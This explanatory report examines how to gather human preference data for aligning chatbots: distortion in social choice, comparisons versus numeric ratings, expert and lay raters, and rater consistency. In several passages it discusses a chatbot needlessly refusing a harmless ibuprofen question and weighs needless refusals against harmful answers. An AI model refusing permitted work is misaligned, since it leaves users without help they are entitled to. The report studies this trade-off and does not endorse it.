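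The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. It is the average value to the group of the best option, divided by the average value of the option the group chose, in the worst case that fits the available information. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

Asking for strengths would fix the example only if people answered honestly. The 51 could win again by claiming that A was worth 1 to them. A majority vote on direction protects a group from this kind of exaggeration but allows distortion.

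Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to chatbots. They assume that values run from 0 to 1 and that each person chooses between two replies according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap in value multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the reply they value more. People who feel strongly also choose more reliably, so the share of people choosing each reply contains some information about strength, but not always enough to identify the reply with the highest average value. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When A is compared with another reply, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, A is chosen about half the time, so it looks no better than any other reply,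 even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

If there are many replies, a developer has almost no chance of finding the special one. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10, so the possible loss grows as people become more consistent. People who always choose the reply they value more reveal nothing about how much more they value it, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If lay people are very consistent about direction, the developer has even more reason to find out how strong their preferences are in some other way.

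The loss also depends on the training method. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote. With standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, distortion can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point.

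*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, later traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the chatbot tends to give before this training. When the two match, a version of standard training that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can therefore avoid the most extreme losses without asking people how strong their preferences are, but they cannot avoid the loss that every method shares.

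All these figures describe worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in practice. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more value. The figure fell to 1.08 with a new method that could serve different coffees to different groups. But losses could be larger for chatbots, because dangerous medical advice does more harm than a poor choice of coffee.

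Developers may also be able to learn about strength of preference without asking for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of people make up a population. With only one comparison each, an indifferent group looks the same as a group split evenly between two strong and opposite views. Other theoretical work in the review shows that, under certain assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three replies reveals much more than asking them to choose between two. Developers could also record how long each choice takes, since response times can indicate how strongly someone feels.

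## Does expertise change which question works better?

Experts don't consistently judge better by comparing than by giving numbers. When examiners in England judged exam scripts, their marks usually predicted candidates' other results better than direct comparisons did. But specialists in Chinese painting agreed with each other more when they compared than when they gave numbers. This contrast is probably due more to the examiners' detailed mark scheme than to how much either group knew. Most studies of lay people test only comparisons, so they can't show whether lay people benefit more than experts from comparing instead of giving numbers.

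### Knowledge, practice and a shared standard

An expert may have any one of three advantages over a lay rater without having the others. A pharmacist who judges the ibuprofen refusal knows the subject, including which blood-pressure tablets are risky to combine with ibuprofen. Someone who has rated a thousand chatbot replies has practice with the scale and probably has settled habits about what deserves a 5. An employee with the developer's guidelines has a written standard, under which a refusal without an explanation might need a change of at least two points.

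Knowledge should help with both direction and size, because a rater who doesn't know how serious the risk is can't tell whether the refusal is excessive. Practice and a written standard should mainly help with size, since they give raters a common idea of what each number means. In Jin and colleagues' arm game, for example, the people teaching the robot rarely failed when giving sizes once they had practised. If this is right, a direction question should help lay people most when they have neither practice nor a standard, both of which a developer can supply.

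### When marks beat direct comparisons

Education researchers call pairwise comparison "comparative judgement", and exam boards have tried using it to keep standards the same from year to year. In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) reanalysed 20 data sets from these trials. The exam scripts came from GCSEs, which pupils in England usually take at 16, and AS levels, which they usually take a year later. Without seeing the marks, examiners had either chosen the better of two scripts or ranked four.

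Gill tested the examiners' choices against the marks in four steps:

1. For each pair, Gill recorded which script the examiner had judged better.
2. Gill then looked up the marks that the original examiners, usually two different people, had given the scripts. The script with the higher mark counted as the winner on marks.
3. Gill found the two candidates' marks on other papers in the same subject and subtracted one from the other.
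4. Gill calculated how strongly each verdict correlated with that difference.

Suppose an examiner preferred Anna's script to Ben's, but Ben's had the higher original mark. If Ben also did much better on the other papers, that pair would count in favour of marks.

Marks predicted the other results better than direct choices did in 16 of the 20 sets. For one set of English language scripts, which 14 examiners compared in 517 pairs, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for direct choices. Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.38 against 0.37 for a geography paper. The sets overlap, because Gill often analysed several groups of comparisons from the same paper. If each exam is counted once, marks did better in six out of eight. The exceptions were English literature and another geography paper, where direct choices did much better in one set of 100 pairs (0.47 against 0.20).

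Gill offers two explanations. Examiners who compare whole scripts may reward different skills from those who follow a mark scheme, and those skills may be less related to marks on other papers. The other papers also had mark schemes, so this test favours marks if candidates differ in how well they write for a mark scheme. The other explanation is that a quick overall choice may be a poorer judgement than careful marking.

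### Many judgements or better judgements?

An earlier experiment gives some evidence about both explanations. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher used 150 GCSE English essays that 17 examiners had each marked in full. Another 16 examiners had compared randomly chosen pairs of the same essays, giving about 13 judgements per essay.

Benton and Gallacher rebuilt every comparison from the marks. If an examiner had compared essays 131 and 20, Benton and Gallacher took a marker's marks for those two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They then turned the real and rebuilt comparisons into scores in the same way, so the only difference was whether each verdict came from looking at two essays together or from marking them separately.

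They judged each method by how well its scores correlated with the candidates' English coursework and English literature results:

| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for strictness and spread | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
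| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The direct comparisons did better than a single mark, but no better overall than comparisons rebuilt from marks. Their advantage therefore came from collecting many judgements and combining them well, rather than from putting two essays side by side. If people have no internal scale, as Laming argues, a mark scheme seems to have been a good enough substitute for these examiners. The markers also had less relevant practice, because they had never marked this paper before and the examiners who made comparisons had.

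Comparing took about as long as marking each essay three times and predicted results about as well as marking it twice. The marking times are rough because they come from a questionnaire, but each comparison took 3.5 minutes, whereas a verdict based on two marks took about 14. If the examiners in Gill's data worked at similar speeds, extra reading time may explain part of the advantage of marks.

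Gill's first explanation looks less likely for these essays. The comparison scores and the average marks correlated at 0.80. Benton and Gallacher calculate that 0.85 was the highest correlation they could expect, given the random error in the comparisons. The two groups of examiners therefore seem to have rewarded much the same skills.

### When painting experts compared

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found the opposite pattern with 15 specialists in Chinese painting. The 150 paintings fell into three types, such as landscapes, and five specialists judged each type. They rated every painting from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, on five qualities, including composition, colour and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of these paintings on the same qualities and could declare ties.

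Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. To calculate W, a researcher adds up the ranks that each painting received. If all five specialists agree, the best painting has a total of 5 and the worst has a total of 250. If their rankings have nothing in common, most totals are close to 127.5. W measures how spread out the totals are, as a share of the maximum:

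$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. W is 1 when all the judges give the same ranking and 0 when every total is the same.

W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This means two specialists' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 when they compared paintings and 0.62 when they rated them. W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

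This test favoured comparisons because each specialist judged a painting in about 24 pairs but rated it only once. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Agreement, corrected for chance with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.37 for the real choices and 0.31 for the converted ones. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs in the real choices and 29% in the converted ones. So the number of judgements can't explain the whole advantage. Some of the rest may come from rounding, since specialists had only five scores for 50 paintings and had to give many of them the same one.

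The order of the tasks may have helped comparisons too. Everyone rated the paintings first, so the specialists had already studied each one and thought about its composition and colour before comparing them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the break may not have removed this effect.

Comparing also took the specialists far longer, about 108 hours against 7 for rating. In 108 hours, Zhao and colleagues could have collected about 15 times as many ratings, and averaging those might have removed much of the difference.

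### Why did the two groups of experts differ?

Gill tested whether a judgement predicted a candidate's other results, which is a test of validity, while Zhao and colleagues mainly tested whether specialists agreed. A shared shortcut can raise agreement without raising validity. The painting study came closest to testing validity when it used groups of three paintings, one each from a high, a middle and a low tier. Comparisons separated the three correctly 92% of the time, and ratings did so 86% of the time. But experts chose the tiers through discussion, so this is still partly a measure of agreement.

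The difference between single decisions and combined rankings explains less of the disagreement between Gill's results and those of Zhao and colleagues. Marks did better than comparisons when Gill tested single decisions, but comparisons did better in a similar test using Zhao and colleagues' converted ratings. When Gill combined many comparisons into a score for each script, marks still did better in three of the four studies where this was possible, for example by 0.84 to 0.77 for one English paper. Gill warns against reading too much into so few studies.

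A better explanation is the standard the experts worked to. Examiners consulted a marking scheme and added up marks for separate answers. The painting specialists also had a written description of each level and could look at reference paintings throughout the task. But the descriptions left a lot to taste. The top level for colour in flower-and-bird paintings, for example, called for "exceptional aesthetic harmony". Even with this help, one specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of paintings given a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

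Two other findings support this explanation. In the painting study, the advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality, which is hard to define, and smallest for colour. Gill also cites an earlier study with Tom Bramley in which examiners judged scripts without a mark scheme and had to rely on their own idea of what each grade looked like. Those examiners presumably knew their subject as well as other examiners do, but they were better at comparing scripts than at grading them.

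Judging the ibuprofen refusal is probably more like grading without a mark scheme, because few developers could write down exactly how cautious a reply should be. A pharmacist might therefore find a 1-to-7 scale as hard to use as anyone else would, despite knowing the risks far better.

### Novices who agreed about the wrong thing

A lack of knowledge causes a different problem, which comparisons don't solve. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock asked three groups to compare the same 168 mathematics scripts, each a page by a first-year student about the properties of an unusual function. The judges chose the script in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The first group were experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), the second were the students themselves, and the third were nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus.

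Jones and Alcock split the experts into two random halves and found that the halves' scores correlated at 0.86. For the students, the correlation was 0.72. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77. The novices' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.64, which is surprisingly high given that the novices couldn't have answered the question.

The novices seem to have done this by judging presentation. In interviews, they justified their choices by features such as layout, while the experts also pointed out mathematical errors. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a crude measure of how much a student had written. File size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' scores, so longer answers did tend to be better.

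The novices' choices were still very consistent with one another. A statistic that measures how well a group's choices fit a single ranking was 0.97 for them, higher than for either half of the experts (0.93 and 0.89). The software chose which pairs to show partly based on earlier answers, which can inflate the statistic. In Benton and Gallacher's data, a similar procedure gave a reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, yet its scores predicted other results less well. Even allowing for this, the novices show how a group can be consistent by sharing a shortcut. Lay raters who don't know the risks of ibuprofen might likewise agree that a confident, well-organised reply is better, and asking them a question without numbers wouldn't prevent this.

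### When a crowd did as well as linguists

Lay people do much better when everyday experience gives them the knowledge they need. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot recruited native English speakers online to compare 50 essays by learners of English. Only 7.5% had training in judging writing. In an earlier study, linguists and language students had judged the same essays, and more than half of them had such training.

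After 370 comparisons each, the crowd's ranking had a reliability of 0.944 and the linguists' ranking 0.937. The two rankings correlated at 0.90. The essays' existing grades explained 53% of the variation in the crowd's ranking and 50% in the linguists', so by this measure the crowd's choices were about as valid as the linguists'.

The task was fairly easy because the essays ranged from beginner to advanced. The software again chose pairs using earlier answers. Thwaites and colleagues report that in later research, where the essays were closer in quality, the crowd needed more comparisons than linguists to reach satisfactory validity. They also cite a meta-analysis of 49 comparison studies, mostly outside language testing, in which novices could produce reliable rankings but needed more comparisons for each text.

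The groups may also notice different things. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* by Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025), a crowd, a group of linguists and a group of trained raters compared the same 25 essays and explained each decision. The researchers concluded from these explanations that the three groups' rankings were not equally valid.

### Do lay people gain more from dropping the number?

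To find out whether expertise matters, researchers need lay people and experts to judge the same material using both scores and comparisons. If lay people's reliability were 0.50 with scores and 0.70 with comparisons, and experts' were 0.80 and 0.85, comparisons would improve reliability by 0.20 for lay people but only 0.05 for experts. Some of that difference may be unavoidable, because experts who start at 0.80 have less room to improve.

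Many studies leave out part of this design. In *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings*, Crossley, Kim and colleagues had experts score 400 essays with a rubric, a written guide to what each score means, and had a crowd of non-experts compare the essays. The researchers judged 92% of the crowd's comparisons reliable enough. But the two groups used different formats, so a difference between their results could come from expertise, format or both. Song and colleagues used both formats, but only with professional translators.

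Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, came closest to the full design. Eight experienced raters and eight novices scored 60 essays by learners of English with a rubric and also compared them with each other. Thwaites and colleagues report that the reliability of the comparisons was 0.89 to 0.91 for novices and 0.92 to 0.94 for experts. The experts therefore still had a small advantage when raters compared essays instead of scoring them.

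Comparing didn't improve reliability overall either. For the whole panel, reliability was 0.92 with comparisons and 0.97 with the rubric, after a statistical model corrected the rubric scores for strict and lenient raters. Half the panel were novices, so the novices can hardly have gained much from comparing unless the experts lost a lot. Sims and colleagues recommend comparisons mainly because they are more practical, for example when a new task has no rubric yet.

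These novices were undergraduates studying how to teach English, so they were not typical lay people. They also had a rubric, so the study doesn't show what would happen if untrained people gave numbers without one. The ordinal task was again pairwise comparison, so there is still no evidence about whether lay people would gain more than experts from the direction question.

### Can practice and examples give lay raters a usable scale?

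Practice and training can make new raters score more alike. Lim (2011) followed 11 raters over several months of real scoring. At first, some newcomers were unusually strict or lenient, or less consistent than the others, but these differences disappeared in later months. A chatbot developer who hires people for a single twenty-minute session wouldn't see this improvement.

A quicker method is to give raters anchors, which are examples that already have a place on the scale. In benchmark rating, one of the two methods in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* by Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), raters place each new text on a scale by comparing it with a fixed set of examples. For the ibuprofen question, a developer could show three replies: the refusal, a reply that explains the risk before recommending a pharmacist, and one that only names a dose. A rater who wants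 something halfway between the first two can say so without deciding what "2 points less cautious" means.

The painting study suggests that anchors won't make everyone use a scale in the same way, since specialists with reference paintings still differed widely. But anchors can be useful after people have answered. Zhao and colleagues used a few paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on to fix points 2, 3 and 4 on the scale, then placed the other paintings using the comparisons. They calculated the final scores with two statistical methods, whose results differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.28 without, although the methods put the paintings in almost the same order even without anchors.

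A developer could similarly have a few trained people place the anchors and many lay raters compare new replies with them. In the painting study, the same specialists did both jobs, so the study doesn't show how well this would work with lay raters.

Developers can also correct for differences between raters without training anyone. Benton and Gallacher subtracted each marker's average from that person's marks and divided by the spread, which narrowed the gap between a single mark and the comparisons in predicting other results. This is reasonable for essays, where a low average probably means a strict marker. It would be a mistake on the size question, because someone who answers "2" to every refusal may want a much less cautious chatbot, and subtracting that person's average would turn every answer into "no change". Dividing by the spread without subtracting the average would at least preserve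 the direction.

The same problem affects the choice of anchors. If the examples have labels such as "good" and "too timid", lay raters will learn the developer's preferred level and may repeat it instead of reporting their own. Anchors for the size question should therefore show how cautious a reply is and let each rater decide which level is right.

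## When is the direction itself hard to judge?

The direction question works only if raters know which way they want the chatbot to change. This can be hard to judge when a reply is already close to what they want, when one change would affect several things they care about, when they have never formed a view, or when they can't tell what the reply will lead to. Asking for a size instead helps a little when a reply is already close. In the other cases, raters are more likely to need a clearer question, more information or a way to say they don't know.

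### Close to the preferred level

Suppose a rater's preferred level of caution is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their impression of any reply varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points. A reply at 80 will nearly always seem too cautious, but one at 61 will seem so only slightly more than half the time.

Let z be the distance between the reply and the preferred level, divided by the noise in the rater's judgement (here, 10 points). If the only options are "more" and "less", the rater picks the right one with probability Φ(z), the same bell-curve function as in Thurstone's model. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

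$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \Phi(z)^2 + [1 - \Phi(z)]^2$$

The rater will give the same answer twice 50% of the time for a reply at 60, 73% for a reply at 70, and 96% for a reply at 80. The formula assumes that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so a rater who remembers the first answer will repeat it more often than these figures suggest. It also assumes a single preferred level, so it does not apply to someone who likes very short and very long replies but nothing in between.

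A researcher could therefore make lay people look consistent or inconsistent about direction just by choosing different replies.

Answers about size are at least as consistent near the preferred level as they are far from it. In this example, the difference between two size answers has a standard deviation of about 14 points wherever the reply is on the scale. For a reply at 60, the rater might ask for 5 points less caution in March and 5 points more in April, which reverses the direction but changes the number by only 10. If errors grow with the size of the gap being judged, as they did in Braida and Durlach's experiment with tones, people judge size best near the preferred level, where they are least consistent about direction. Wrong directions also do little harm near that level, provided the developer changes the chatbot in small steps.

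*Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* (Cheung, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of finding how sweet people like their drinks. In the study, 21 adults tasted sugar water and vanilla milk at five levels of sweetness. In one task, they chose between two drinks, and each new pair contained the last winner and a neighbouring level, until the winner had beaten both its neighbours. In the other, they rated how much they liked each drink on a 100-point scale, and the researchers worked out their favourite level from the ratings. Everyone repeated both tasks on other days. The choices tended to give more repeatable results, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). People who preferred sweeter drinks in one task mostly did so in the other, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89.

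Developers sometimes leave out close cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better", because people often reversed their slight preferences. That makes sense for predicting clear preferences, but a developer making final adjustments to a chatbot has mostly close cases left.

### What an "about right" option changes

Food companies have long asked the direction question with a middle option. Popper and Kroll describe these "just-about-right" scales in *Goldilocks would approve*. A typical scale has five points: much too strong, somewhat too strong, just about right, somewhat too weak and much too weak. The three-point version measures only direction.

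To see what the middle option does, suppose the rater in the example calls a reply "about right" whenever it seems to be within 10 points of 60. The chances of repeating or reversing an answer then become:

| Level of the reply | Same answer, two options | Opposite answers, two options | Same answer, with "about right" | Opposite answers, with "about right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 5% |
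| 70 | 73% | 27% | 48% | 2% |
| 80 | 96% | 4% | 73% | under 1% |
| 90 | over 99% | under 1% | 96% | under 1% |

The "about right" option nearly eliminates reversals, but it often makes raters less likely to repeat their exact answer. For a reply at 70, the rater sometimes answers "about right" and sometimes "less". A researcher who counted only exact matches would conclude that the option had made the rater less consistent, although the rater's impressions are the same with or without it. It is better to count reversals separately.

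Many people avoid the middle option even when it is the only sensible answer. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), more than 2,000 people compared two samples of the same food, mostly potato chips. In the main American tests, only about 30% chose "no preference" when there was a single option for it. Adding one or two more ways of saying "no preference" raised this to as much as 60%. People may assume that nobody would ask them to compare two things unless they differed.

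Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave people pairs of identical chips, juices or cookies, and most reported a preference. Slightly fewer did so when they rated how much they liked each sample. Of the rating scales, the six-point one produced the fewest false preferences because it had the fewest categories, which makes ties more likely.

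A chatbot developer could run the same check by showing raters two copies of one reply. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using identical pairs to find and exclude people who avoid saying "no preference". The direction question has no exact equivalent, because nobody knows in advance which reply matches a rater's preferred level. People also differ in how readily they commit to an answer. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found that raters tend to be consistent in this from one comparison of chatbot replies to the next, so "about right" probably covers a wider range for some raters than for others.

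The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction. Popper and Kroll point out that hardly anyone thinks orange juice could have too much fresh orange flavour. People also keep asking for more cheese on a pizza after they have started to like it less, and they tend to call coffee too bitter even when some bitterness makes them like it more. Similarly, few raters would call a chatbot too accurate or not preachy enough. If a developer asks whether replies should be "safer", most people will probably say yes, however cautious the replies already are.

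This bias can lead to a worse product. Popper and Kroll describe a 1998 study of five lemonades in which the just-about-right answers pointed to 9.5% sugar as the best level, while liking ratings pointed to 10.5%. A separate group that tasted both preferred the sweeter one. The researchers suggested that people call a drink "too sweet" because they think sugar is unhealthy, even if they enjoy it, but a later test of this idea was inconclusive. Raters might likewise ask for more caution because it sounds responsible, then choose the less cautious reply for themselves.

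Popper and Kroll also warn against treating the share of people who want a change as the size of the change they want. If 40% call a drink too weak in flavour and 25% call it not sweet enough, the flavour may still need the smaller adjustment. To work out the size of the change from the shares, a company needs to know how quickly the answers change as the recipe does, which it usually doesn't know when it has tested only one or two versions. The shares also don't show which fault matters most. *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* (2026) found that coffee drinkers' liking differed between coffees they found too strong and too weak, but was almost the same for coffees with too much and too little acidity.

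Asking for directions can change how people rate the whole product. Richard Popper and others found that people who answered just-about-right questions about four dairy desserts gave different overall ratings from people who only rated how much they liked them. Asking how strong each taste was did not have this effect. A developer who wants both directions and overall ratings should therefore consider getting them from different people.

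### Changes that help and harm at once

If a chatbot refuses less often, it will help more people with harmless questions but may also give out more dangerous information. Suppose making it one step less cautious would lead to 50 fewer needless refusals and one more harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations. Someone who thinks a harmful answer is as bad as 20 needless refusals should want the change, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 100 should not.

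Raters can't weigh this trade-off if they are asked only whether the AI should be more or less cautious. They may think of the ibuprofen refusal one day and a poisoning the next, and give opposite answers without changing their values. Asking how much less cautious it should be doesn't help, because they still have to guess what they would be giving up.

The developer could state the trade-off instead: "Would you accept one more harmful answer to avoid 50 needless refusals?" This is still a question about direction, but every rater judges the same trade-off. If a rater says yes, the developer can ask about 25 refusals, and if the rater says no, about 100. A few answers would show roughly how the rater weighs the two harms. Asking raters to name the number of refusals themselves would probably cause the same trouble as asking mock jurors for dollar amounts.

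No published study seems to have tested this with refusals, but a study of lemonade offers a little evidence. *Measuring optimal sweetness/sourness in lemonade* compared a question about sweetness alone with one about the balance between sweetness and sourness. Answers about the balance were more sensitive to how much people liked the drink.

One word can also refer to several qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Asking the same people again won't reveal this, because each can consistently apply their own meaning. The developer has to ask raters what they meant, or replace "helpful" with something more specific.

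People are less consistent when the considerations conflict, even if they know exactly what they are trading off. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked lay people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. People judged 60 pairs in each session and could take part in up to five sessions, typically about two days apart.

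Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients in random positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest pairs, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two others, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were most consistent about the two easiest pairs. They were less consistent when their other answers implied that they found the two patients about equally deserving, as the formula for z predicts.

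These figures make people look more consistent than they were. Someone with a 20% chance of departing from their usual choice will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also compared each answer with the person's own most common one, which makes even guessing look fairly consistent. Someone who tossed a coin would depart from their most common answer only about 34% of the time over six appearances, or 38% over ten, so a 20% departure rate is more than half of what guessing would produce.

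### Views that are changing or were never there

Some of those reversals may be changes of mind, since asking about kidneys several times gives people a chance to work out what they think. In those cases, a developer would want to follow the later answers. If the reversals are due to tiredness or inattention, neither answer deserves more weight.

To separate the two, Keswani and colleagues worked out what rule each person seemed to follow in each session:

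1. They fitted a model to the person's 60 choices, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each of the eight facts.
2. They used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients.
3. They measured how often the predictions matched, after correcting for chance.

If someone's repeated choices flip but the models of their choices stay much the same, the person is probably applying a steady rule with some noise. If the models differ, the rule may have changed. Keswani and colleagues split 404 people at the median on both measures. They found that 147 were relatively stable on both, 153 were relatively unstable on both, 55 had relatively unstable choices but stable models, and 49 had the reverse.

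People with steady choices gradually relied on fewer facts and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. They might have been settling on a considered view, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Another weakness of the method is that sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so someone who answers erratically will seem to follow a different rule in each session even if their values haven't changed. That may be why the two kinds of instability were so strongly correlated (0.65). The repeated pairs offer a simpler check, because each appeared twice within a session as well as across sessions. Someone who reverses 15% of choices both within an hour and over a week is probably just answering erratically, while someone who reverses 5% within an hour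 and 15% over a week has probably changed their views.

The distinction affects how a developer should use old data. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small AI model on each person's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase as people made more choices after training. Relying on newer answers should help if a person's views are changing, while averaging old and new answers should help if the answers are just noisy.

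Other people may have no view to change. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", which people make up on the spot because someone asked. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers were only weakly related to their own answers to the same question at another time. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. For example, probably few lay people have considered whether a chatbot should contradict a grieving user who believes that a dead relative is sending signs, but many would still tick "more" or "less" if asked.

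When asked the same forced-choice question twice, a person with no view will give the same answer about half the time. So will a person with a clear view if the reply is exactly at their preferred level. The developer can tell them apart by showing replies that are plainly too timid or too reckless. The person with a clear view will judge these consistently, while the person who is guessing will still repeat their answer only about half the time.

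Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct as they answer. Someone who rates a routine greeting very differently on two occasions probably has no preference about it. But someone who changes their mind about the grieving user may be weighing two real considerations, honesty one day and kindness the next. Those answers carry some information, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest improving the question instead of discarding the answers.

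Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem, since people without a view can pick numbers too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those majorities may have been so narrow that removing any group of raters would have reversed them, but the inconsistent raters' numbers still affected the results.

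A "don't know" option is easy to add, but it identifies only some of these people. In Krosnick and Berent's study, offering voters this option did not make the remaining answers significantly more consistent. Repeating a few questions is a better test because it doesn't rely on people admitting that they have no opinion. For a question like the one about the grieving user, the developer could also give raters the main arguments on each side and some time to think before asking again.

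### Consequences that raters can't check

A rater with settled values may still not know which way a reply should change. For example, a lay person usually can't tell whether the ibuprofen dose a chatbot gives is safe.

Even experts disagree when they have to predict consequences. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. The raters couldn't check whether any of the research would succeed. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. Baig and colleagues treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one and checked how often raters from a different discussion pair preferred it too:

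| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The raters' first answers were barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve them overall, but afterwards the raters who felt sure were right more often than the others, as measured by agreement. This finding comes from only 18 comparisons, all between proposals that answered the same prompt. For proposals that answered different prompts, requiring a 2-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

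This is some of the better evidence for asking about size when the direction is uncertain, because the gap in scores helped identify directions that other people would share. But it helped only when raters were confident and had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, confident raters whose scores for two proposals differed by at least 2 points agreed with others only 46% of the time. A large gap is no more useful than a small one if the rater has misunderstood the material.

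Baig and colleagues used the clearest preferences to build a test of 92 pairs and estimated that experienced researchers would match its labels 77% of the time. The best AI model in the original tests, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The 77% estimate applies only to experienced researchers, and only to pairs where one rater was confident and saw a large difference. It doesn't measure how well lay people can judge research, or how often the labels are correct, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better results.

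The recorded discussions show why raters disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier research. More information can correct both. In another 23%, the raters made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, which only the results of the research could settle. In a further 21%, the raters weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is the same difficulty as weighing help against harm.

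Confidence reports may be less useful from lay people, who often don't know what they are missing. For instance, the social science postgraduates who judged mathematics scripts by their presentation might have felt quite sure of their choices.

However, Prolific studied what made one chatbot reply beat another and found that substance outweighed surface qualities, such as length and flattery, by about 2.5 to 1. The study covered all kinds of conversation, including those where people can easily tell whether an answer is any good. Surface qualities could count for more when people rate medical advice or computer code that they can't test.

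Careful reading may help a little. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people who reread a reply were more likely to agree with others about which reply was better. But a lay person can't learn from rereading whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood-pressure tablet. A developer could first ask a pharmacist to describe the risk, then show lay raters that description alongside the reply. The raters could then answer the part of the question that depends on what they want, without having to guess how dangerous the combination is.
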